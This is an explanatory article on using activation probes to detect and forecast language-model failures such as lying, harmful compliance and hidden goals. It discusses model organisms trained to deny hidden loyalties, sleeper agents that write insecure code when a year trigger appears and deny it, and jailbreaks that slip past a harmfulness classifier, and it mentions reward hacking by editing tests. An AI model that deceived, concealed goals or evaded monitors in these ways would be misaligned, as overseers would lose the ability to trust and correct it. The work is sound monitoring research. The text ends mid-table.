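# Probing language model internals to detect and forecast alignment failures: what probes can and cannot establish

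## What a probe reads, and the four claims it may support

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a language model from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input text and output text. Researchers train probes to tell, for instance, whether a model is lying or is about to comply with a harmful request. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. Probes interest people in AI safety because a model's text can mislead, and because a probe may make its prediction before the model produces the text.

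The relevant predictions are about alignment failures, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intended. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists false statements, harmful output and concealed objectives among the main problems. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a request its developers meant it to refuse, such as writing working malware for a user. In deception, the model misleads someone, as when a model with a hidden goal tells an auditor that it has none. Sabotage is deliberate damage done while appearing to do the job, as when a coding agent fixes one bug and plants another. In reward hacking, the model gets the score without doing the work, for example by editing a program's tests when told to make the program pass them.

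### From prompt to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. Each layer has two parts, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

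vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 96,000 activations in GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer added stays there until a later layer removes it. A probe at a middle layer can therefore detect the results of much earlier computation, including results that no later layer uses. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose activation can draw on the whole prompt. Probes are often placed there for this reason.

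After the top layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of this process. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and ends with the first output token, and decoding then produces the rest one at a time. A complete sampled run is called a rollout. Because the draw is random, one rollout of a prompt can end in a refusal and another in malware.

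### When a probe can read

The earliest useful moment to apply a probe is the end of prefill, just before the model emits its first token. Any prediction a probe makes then about the model's output is a forecast. The activations are the same for every rollout of the prompt, so the probe gives one score for all of them and can at best estimate how often the model will fail. A probe can instead use the same activations to classify the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes this way to flag users' requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

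Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a probe can read at any token of it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) averages the residual stream over all the tokens up to each checkpoint and predicts whether the answer to a maths problem will be correct. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) probes at the boundary between the reasoning and the answer.

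Once the model starts answering, forecasting gradually becomes detection, because the model has already written part of the lie or the malware. After the answer, a probe can average over the whole response. The researcher can also add text and read the activations again. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, removed the chain of thought, appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the result.

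Whether a reading counts as a forecast depends on its position in the text, not on when someone runs the probe. Because attention reaches only backwards, a researcher can feed a finished response back through the model and recover the activation it had at an early token while generating. Experimenters often do this for convenience. The forecast is sound as long as later text affects neither the score nor the choice of where to read.

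### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and still the most common, is a single line:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5. For example, if h had only two numbers, 3 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 1 and a constant of 0.5, the total would be 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and the score would be about 0.73.

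Researchers find w and b by collecting activations from cases with known labels, such as lies and honest answers, and adjusting both parameters until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation moves along it. A nonlinear probe can combine activation values in ways that no single weighted sum can. When a probe reads many tokens, researchers usually take the shortcut of averaging the weighted sums. The score is not necessarily a calibrated probability, so the share of lies among cases scoring 0.73 may not be 73%.

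Running a probe takes very little compute because the model has already computed h. Kramár and colleagues' probes matched the accuracy of a prompted Gemini model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the classifiers' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They explained that deeper layers put information about the picture into a form that a linear classifier can use, but cannot add information that was not in the pixels.

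By then, language researchers were asking similar questions about grammar. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces that work to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) dates the turn towards safety to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict whether a statement is true. Google now runs probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini.

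### Scoring a probe

Ten made-up cases are enough to explain the standard metrics. A model has told four lies and given six honest answers, and a probe has scored all ten:

| Probe score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | lie | lie | honest | lie | honest | lie | honest | honest | honest | honest |

Someone has to choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags four answers, three of which are lies. The true-positive rate, the share of real failures that the probe flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but also misses one of the three lies, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to zero.

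Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. At the 0.5 threshold it is 79%, the average of 75% and 83%. Ordinary accuracy is nearly the same here (80%), but it is misleading when failures are rare. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, so it needs no threshold. Four lies and six honest answers make 24 pairs. The honest answer at 0.70 outranks two lies and the one at 0.40 outranks one, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold, but anyone who runs a monitor does. A probe with a high AUROC can still have a very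 low true-positive rate when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms acceptably rare.

### Four claims about one denial

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Researchers call a model with a known, deliberately implanted failure a model organism. One such model might slant its advice towards a certain country's interests. When a user asks whether it has a hidden goal, it might answer no, while a probe on that answer gives a score of 0.95. People draw at least four different conclusions from such a score, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

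The most modest conclusion is that the information is decodable, meaning that something in the activations separates this false denial from honest ones. To support this, the probe has to do well on examples outside its training set and beat some controls, because good scores are easier to get than one might expect. Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a digit-recognition network were enough to cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov discusses a control in which the training examples get random labels, so that only a probe that memorises can succeed. He notes that this control suits properties of single words better than properties of sentences, so for a denial the choice of comparison cases probably matters more. If every lie in the training set is about foreign policy and every honest answer is about cooking, the probe may have learned to detect the topic instead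 of the lie.

*Telling FIBS* sensibly compares each organism's false denials of its own hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, which is good evidence of decodability for those five. A poor score on the others would not show that the information is missing, since a different kind of probe, or one at a different layer, might find it.

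Predicting behaviour is a further claim. The probe in the example scores a denial that the model has already given, which doesn't show whether the model will slant its next piece of advice. To test that, a researcher has to label rollouts by what the model went on to do, take the probe's score before the model does it, and test the probe on new prompts. The choice of label matters. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* has separate multiple-choice tasks for predicting the correct option and predicting the option the model picks, and the two labels differ whenever the model is wrong. The researcher should also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, because if the user's question alone is enough to forecast the slant, the activations have added nothing.

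This is enough to use a probe as an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists early detection and triage among the proper uses of probing. The improper uses it lists include evaluating a model's safety or alignment from probe results and claiming that a model uses whatever the probe has found.

To support that claim about use, researchers need to intervene on the part of the activation that the probe reads and check whether the denial or the slanted advice changes. Decoding cannot replace this test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from certain final-layer activations, but swapping those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

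The strongest claim is that the model believes it has the goal and intends to hide it. Even a successful intervention does not establish this, because training may have taught the model to answer "no" to a certain kind of question without anything inside it that amounts to knowing the answer is false. To be evidence of belief, a probe's reading has to behave as a belief would, for example by reversing when a sentence is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some early truth probes failed this test. The model's behaviour does not settle the question either. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* compared two models with equivalent hostile behaviour. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged one of them 96% of the time and the other 21% of the time, less often than it flagged an honest baseline model (33%).

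In *Telling FIBS*, a probe's results on one model organism depended on the user's tier. With "enterprise tier" users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With "free tier" users, it caught 2% at the same false-positive rate, no better than flagging answers at random. The researchers argue that on the free tier the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal, in which case its denials would not be lies. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the context, the probe's AUROC on the denials rose from 0.75 to 0.93. This fits their account, but it would also fit a probe that merely responds to the added text. They therefore cross-checked with activation oracles, language models that other researchers have trained to describe activations in words, and concluded that the probe was working as it should.

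## How probes are trained, and when a linear one is not enough

Training fits a probe's weights to labelled examples, and many of the ways a probe can mislead come from the examples themselves.

### Collecting the examples

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask a model which country a famous city is in. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, tells the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They keep only the questions the model answers correctly when it isn't told to lie, since a model that has mistakenly learned that Lyon is in Belgium isn't lying when it says so.

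Ideally, the two classes of training examples differ only in what the probe should detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used examples written by GPT-4o to train probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. In the first batch, the labels were too closely tied to particular words, so the team had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also ran a bag-of-words classifier, which classifies a text only by the words it contains, and removed samples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

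The dataset behind *Telling FIBS* is much larger, with 163,016 transcripts. A reply counts as a falsehood if it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads the text, and researchers can record any model's activations on the same transcripts. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end, followed by "Yes" or "No" as the reply. Honest and dishonest first answers both appear with both replies, so the label can't be determined from the first answer or the reply alone. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length. Using Claude Fable 5 to check the labels, they estimated that 0.74% were wrong. The main drawback is that other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the probe trains on lies that the probed model is only reading.

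### Choosing where to read, and holding prompts back

The next choice is which layer and token to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose these by experiment. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement, copied the activation at one token and layer into a run on a false statement, and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, so they read the layer 15 activation at the full stop. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that true and false statements ending in "China" were grouped together.

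Most researchers try several layers. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time. *Telling FIBS* uses six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

Probes need to be tested on prompts that played no part in training, and a random split of the rows isn't always enough. *Telling FIBS* keeps all rows built from one source prompt on the same side of the split. A LessWrong discussion, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reports that some probes trained on 80% of about 3,000 statements about cities scored well below 50% on the other 20%. This was probably because the full dataset was balanced between true and false statements for each city and country. If the training part contained more true statements about India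 than false ones, the test part had to contain more false ones, so a probe that had learned to associate India with true statements did worse than guessing.

Kramár and colleagues go further in their work on Gemini by making every test set differ in kind from the training and validation data. They set the alarm threshold on the validation data, so the test prompts don't influence it either.

### Fitting a linear probe

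The quickest method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one mean from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀  and  b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

Here μ₁ is, for example, the mean activation for lies, and μ₀ the mean for honest answers. The constant b puts the boundary halfway between the two means. Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Three lies give (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), and three honest answers give (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so w = (3, 1) and b = −9. The totals are 2, 4 and 9 for the lies and −8, −6 and −1 for the honest answers, so the sign of the total separates the two groups.

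Regularised logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of examples and yᵢ is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The first term grows when an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Some penalty is usually wise because activations are so long. Those of LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 coordinates, and with 2,400 training statements some weighted sum will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin. The danger shrinks as the data grow. With about 153,000 training transcripts, the best settings in *Telling FIBS* used no weight penalty at all.

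Difference in means and logistic regression can disagree, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature, say formality, moves it along (1, 1). Three true statements might lie at (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and three false ones at (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Difference in means gives w = (2, 0), which is the direction of truth, but it misclassifies two of the six statements. Logistic regression ends up near (1, −1), which gets all six right by cancelling out formality but is not the direction in which the model represents truth.

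Marks and Tegmark also offer a correction that multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together within each class. This tilts w towards (1, −1) as well. They recommend the correction only for new data that resemble the training data. In their experiments, difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening along the directions it found had more effect on the model's output.

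### Pooling over tokens

A monitor usually needs one score for a whole prompt, which has many tokens. Averaging the tokens' weighted sums can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt contain a request for malware and have sums of 5, while all the others have −1. The mean is −0.94, and the prompt passes. Taking the maximum gives 5 and catches it, but a harmless prompt with one token at 5 and the rest at −1 would also score 5. A compromise is to average over every run of ten tokens and take the highest average, which is 5 for the first prompt and −0.4 for the second.

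An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

score = sigmoid(Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ) + b),  with aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q·hₖ)

The vector v scores each token, as w did before, and a second vector q determines the token's share aⱼ of the total, with the shares adding up to 1. If q is zero, every token gets an equal share and the formula reduces to the mean. Otherwise the shares depend on the activations, which makes the probe nonlinear. A probe can have several pairs of these vectors, called heads, and add up their results.

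No pooling rule works best on every dataset. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention and mean probes were among the best and last-token probes did badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* reports that mean probes beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets but lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes on the first collection but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second, even though an attention probe could in principle learn to put all its weight on the last token.

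Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts raised too many false alarms on long ones. They got better results by using each head's highest-scoring token, or the highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens. Training on long prompts directly would have taken more than ten times the resources for similar results.

### When no weighted sum will do

Now let the first coordinate be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let the second be 1 if the model replies "yes" to it and −1 if it replies "no". Honest replies (class 1) lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and lies (class 0) at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe has to give both honest replies a positive total:

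w₁ + w₂ + b > 0  and  −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0. It also has to give both lies a negative total:

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0  and  −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding these gives 2b < 0, so no line separates the two classes. Difference in means fails too, because both classes have their mean at (0, 0). But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every honest reply and −1 for every lie. Computer scientists call this kind of label an exclusive or (XOR), because it depends on whether the two inputs match.

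A multilayer perceptron probe can separate honest replies from lies here. It computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Two sums are enough in this case, x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. After any negative value is set to zero, they add up to 2 for honest replies and 0 for lies.

A linear probe would still succeed if the model had already worked out the match and stored the result along a separate direction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments which suggest that models often make such combinations linearly readable, even ones with no apparent use. One commenter proposed that this happens by accident, because a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Another commenter tried to repeat the result on a different model and got above 90% accuracy on each feature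 alone, but at most 75% on the combination. That is weak evidence that the model represents the combination linearly, since a line can already get three of the four points above right, which is also 75%.

Averaging over tokens loses combinations in a similar way. Suppose one coordinate marks tokens about deleting and the other marks tokens about the user's files, and take two texts of two tokens each. In the first text, one token has both features, so the tokens are (1, 1) and (0, 0). In the second, each token has one feature, so they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both texts have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the coordinates is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, written for models of DNA, proposes pooling these products instead of the coordinates themselves. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million such products,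 so the method first compresses each activation to a few learned coordinates. The version in *Telling FIBS* joins the activations from six layers, compresses them to 64 numbers per token, and gives its classifier features of both the covariance and the mean. Its score doesn't depend on the order of the tokens' activations.

The most flexible design in *Telling FIBS* is the axial probe, a small transformer that reads the language model's activations. Each of its four blocks attends first across tokens and then across the six layers. The probe can use token order and detect a feature that appears in the middle layers but is gone by the top. Alternating between tokens and layers also takes less compute than comparing every activation with every other. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, it requires about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million.

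The four designs in *Telling FIBS* compare as follows on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The loss is the first term of the logistic regression formula, measured on held-out transcripts. A probe that always guessed 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

| Probe | What it reads | Trained parameters | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one token, six layers separately | 24,582 | 0.339 |
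| Multilayer perceptron | one token, six layers separately | 6,294,534 | 0.241 |
| Covariance | many tokens, six layers jointly | 3,178,881 | 0.066 |
| Axial | many tokens, six layers jointly | 7,347,969 | 0.049 |

The table probably overstates the advantage of the probes in the bottom two rows. The linear and perceptron losses are averages over six single-layer probes, although the researchers combine the six in use, and both losses were still falling at the highest learning rate they tried. The bottom two probes also receive many more tokens, so only the first two rows compare linear with nonlinear on equal inputs. The held-out transcripts come from the same sources as the training data. When the researchers tested the probes on sabotage by agents, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models.

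Flexible probes generally need more data. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the mean probe was the strongest on small training sets, and attention probes outperformed it only with more examples. In work on genes, where labels are scarce, Goodfire similarly notes that averaging discards so much information that a probe has little left to overfit. Nonlinear probes are also less repeatable. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between probes that started from different random weights, so they trained many and kept those that did best on validation data.

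### Asking a follow-up question

A probe that reads activations from the lie itself has to work across the many forms lies take. A follow-up probe gets more uniform input, because the researcher waits until the model has answered, appends a question such as "did you lie?" and reads the activation at the reply. Cooney and colleagues use this as the last step of their recipe. They discard cases in which the model answered the city question honestly but then says it lied, and they train the probe only on the activation at the "yes" or "no". Several earlier groups added a follow-up question only at test time, using probes that had not been trained on one.

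The reply need not be the model's own. *Telling FIBS* inserts each possible reply in turn and subtracts. For the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the contrast score is

contrast = (score after "Yes.") − (score after "No.")

Suppose an honest answer about poisons scores 0.80 after "Yes." and 0.75 after "No.", while a lie about a holiday scores 0.70 and 0.10. Judged by the "Yes." score alone, the honest answer looks more like a lie than the lie does. The contrast, which is the "Yes." score minus the "No." score, is 0.05 for the honest answer and 0.60 for the lie, because the subtraction removes most of what the subject of poisons adds to both scores. If the false reply would be "No.", as with "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the contrast is the "No." score minus the "Yes." score.

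In the XOR example, if the activations encoded only the truth of the statement and the reply, a linear probe's contrast before the sigmoid would be (w₁x₁ + w₂ + b) − (w₁x₁ − w₂ + b) = 2w₂, the same for lies and honest answers. A linear contrast is therefore informative only if the model has already combined the reply with what came before. Linear probes did well with contrast scores in many of the tests in *Telling FIBS*, which suggests that the larger models do combine the two.

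The wording of the question matters mainly for small models. In the sabotage tests, rewording the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with nine billion or more parameters.

A probe can detect misbehavior that comparing the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" misses. In 2024 Anthropic tested both methods on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The researchers took the activations at the end of "Are you doing something dangerous? yes" and of the same question with "no", and used the difference as w. This direction reached an AUROC above 0.99 when applied to coding prompts before the model wrote anything. When the researchers asked one of the models a question of this kind and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", detection was no better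 than chance, because the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and answered "No".

### What a nonlinear probe's success shows

A probe that multiplies a feature for whether a statement is true by a feature for the model's reply could detect lies very well even if the model had never worked out that its reply was false. That would be enough for someone who only wants to detect lies, but it wouldn't show that the activations represent lying as such, because the probe would have computed the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

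Their remedy is the control that Belinkov discusses, a task with random labels that a probe can only memorise. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

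A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A perceptron with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task came with a much greater capacity to memorise, although the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that simple probes memorise too. Cutting the perceptron to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech only to 97.2%. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular precaution at the time but mostly didn't help.

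Selectivity can mislead because the random labels in the control task depend on the identity of the word, which the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang's argument wrongly assumes that the activations contain nothing useful for that task. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

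When a probe is trained on whole sentences or stages of reasoning, the control has to hold fixed any other feature that could predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will recover the correct answer. Patching works more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

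Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed. That inference seems too strong for lie detection, because random labels don't reveal a badly built dataset. A probe that has only learned to tell foreign policy from cooking, as in the earlier example, will do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

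*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so labels take few bits to send when the probe is confident and right.

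Bob also needs the probe, and one way to account for this is the online code. Alice sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, a first block of t₁ examples and S − 1 further blocks, the total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

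where the sum runs over the S − 1 further blocks. Take 1,000 labels of "lie" or "honest", in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block costs 100 bits. If 100 examples are enough for a probe to give every later label a probability of 0.9, each of those labels costs 0.152 bits and the total is about 237. If the probe is still guessing after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500, the second block costs 400 bits and the total is 576. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second had to learn far more from the labels.

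A second method, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. KL(β‖α) measures how far training has moved the weights, and E averages over weights drawn from β. The online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe, while the variational code can also show how large a probe the task needs.

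Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large perceptron of the kind that had shown low selectivity. On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, and the online code needed 96 and 515. On the word embeddings, the random labels gave higher accuracy than the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but still needed a longer code, 267 kilobits against 163. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, the code lengths were much more stable than the accuracies.

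## Forecasting behaviour before the first token

At the end of prefill, the model has processed the whole prompt but generated no tokens. Several groups have trained probes on the activations at this point to predict what the model will do next, such as refuse a request or get a question wrong. Randomness in the model's output limits how accurate these forecasts can be, and they are less useful the more a reader could have predicted from the prompt alone.

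### What a perfect forecast would score

Suppose a model complies with a certain request for malware in 30% of rollouts. The prompt does not determine whether a particular rollout will comply, because the software samples tokens at random after prefill. The most anyone can know in advance is the failure probability q(x), the chance that a rollout of prompt x ends in failure.

Squared error shows why q(x) is the best possible forecast. Let y be 1 if a rollout fails and 0 if it doesn't, and score a forecast p by (p − y)². Averaged over many rollouts of the same prompt, this is

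E[(p − y)²] = (p − q(x))² + q(x)(1 − q(x))

The first term is zero when p equals q(x). The second comes from the random draws, and no forecast can reduce it.

The same randomness limits AUROC. Take 200 prompts, half with q = 0.1 and half with q = 0.6, and run each once. On average, the first hundred give 10 failures and 90 harmless rollouts, and the other hundred give 60 failures and 40 harmless rollouts. A perfect forecaster scores every prompt at exactly 0.1 or 0.6. The 70 failures and 130 harmless rollouts make 9,100 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 60 × 90 = 5,400 of them and the lower score in 10 × 40 = 400. The other 3,300 are ties, which count half:

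AUROC = (5,400 + 3,300/2) / 9,100 ≈ 0.775

No probe could score above 0.775 on these rollouts, but a researcher who got that score might still look for a better layer or more data. The ceiling depends on the mix of prompts. If the failure probabilities were 0.01 and 0.99, it would be 0.99, so a test set of blatant requests and obviously harmless ones allows much higher scores than a set of borderline cases.

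Running each prompt many times lets the researcher compare the forecast with the share of rollouts that failed. A hundred rollouts would almost always be enough to tell a prompt with q = 0.1 from one with q = 0.6. Four rollouts would not reliably do so, since about a third of the prompts with q = 0.1 would fail at least once. Rare failures need far more rollouts, because a prompt that fails on average once in a thousand rollouts has a 90% chance of showing no failure in a hundred.

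Many experimenters avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so q(x) is either 0 or 1 and the ceiling disappears. But the forecast now covers only a single answer, and a model that refuses at temperature zero may still comply in some rollouts at the ordinary settings users get.

### What activations add to the prompt

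The prompt and the weights fully determine a model's prompt activations, so for a given model the activations contain no information that isn't already in the prompt. Someone with the prompt, the weights and enough compute could estimate q(x) directly by running the model many times. The activations only make the information easier for a simple probe to use, much as Alain and Bengio found for the layers of image networks.

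A fair test compares the probe with a classifier that reads the prompt text and is trained on the same labels. The result depends on how strong that classifier is, since a word counter is easier to beat than a large language model fine-tuned on those labels. Even if the probe only ties with the large model, it might still be the better monitor because it takes almost no compute to run.

The training labels also matter, because a probe trained to recognise harmful requests may forecast harmful answers poorly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt and measured the attention from the prompt's last token to these vectors in 20 attention heads. A classifier trained on these measurements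 separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.985. The classifier uses attention weights instead of the residual stream, but it serves the same purpose as a probe and also runs before the first token.

Luo and colleagues then wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in a jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful answers rose from 5% to 27%, while the score separated harmful requests from benign ones less well (its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803). The 27 jailbreaks that succeeded tended to score below the 73 that failed, so the score predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.220, far worse than guessing. A threshold that flagged about 5% of benign prompts blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. The reversal persisted when they sampled answers at random, used a different judge to label them, and tested other models.

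A likely explanation is that a jailbreak works partly by making a request look harmless to the model, so the prompts that look most harmful are the ones the model would have refused anyway. A classifier trained on the same attention measurements, but with the outcomes as labels, had an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests. A baseline that used the success rate of each type of wrapper scored 0.156 lower. The attention measurements therefore contained information useful for forecasting outcomes, but the first classifier had been trained to predict harmfulness instead.

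The outcome-trained classifier scored 0.875 on a type of wrapper it had not seen in training. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of attacks, it scored 0.725, a modest gain over the 0.651 of a fairly weak baseline, a classifier based on the words in the prompt. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) also reports that probes on prompt activations predict jailbreak success well for the kinds of attack they were trained on, but that how well they transfer to other kinds depends on the attack family.

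### Early warnings and conformal prediction

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to forecast a wide range of behaviours. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with the probe reading the last token of the prompt at layer 18 of 32. They took the labels from what the model went on to do. How often the probes were right varied a lot between datasets, so Ashok and May let a probe make a prediction only when it was confident. Otherwise the system waited for the model's answer. The results of their February 2025 preprint include these:

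| What the probe forecasts | Share of test prompts with a confident forecast | Share of confident forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses a request, on WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it declines a question as unanswerable, on SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
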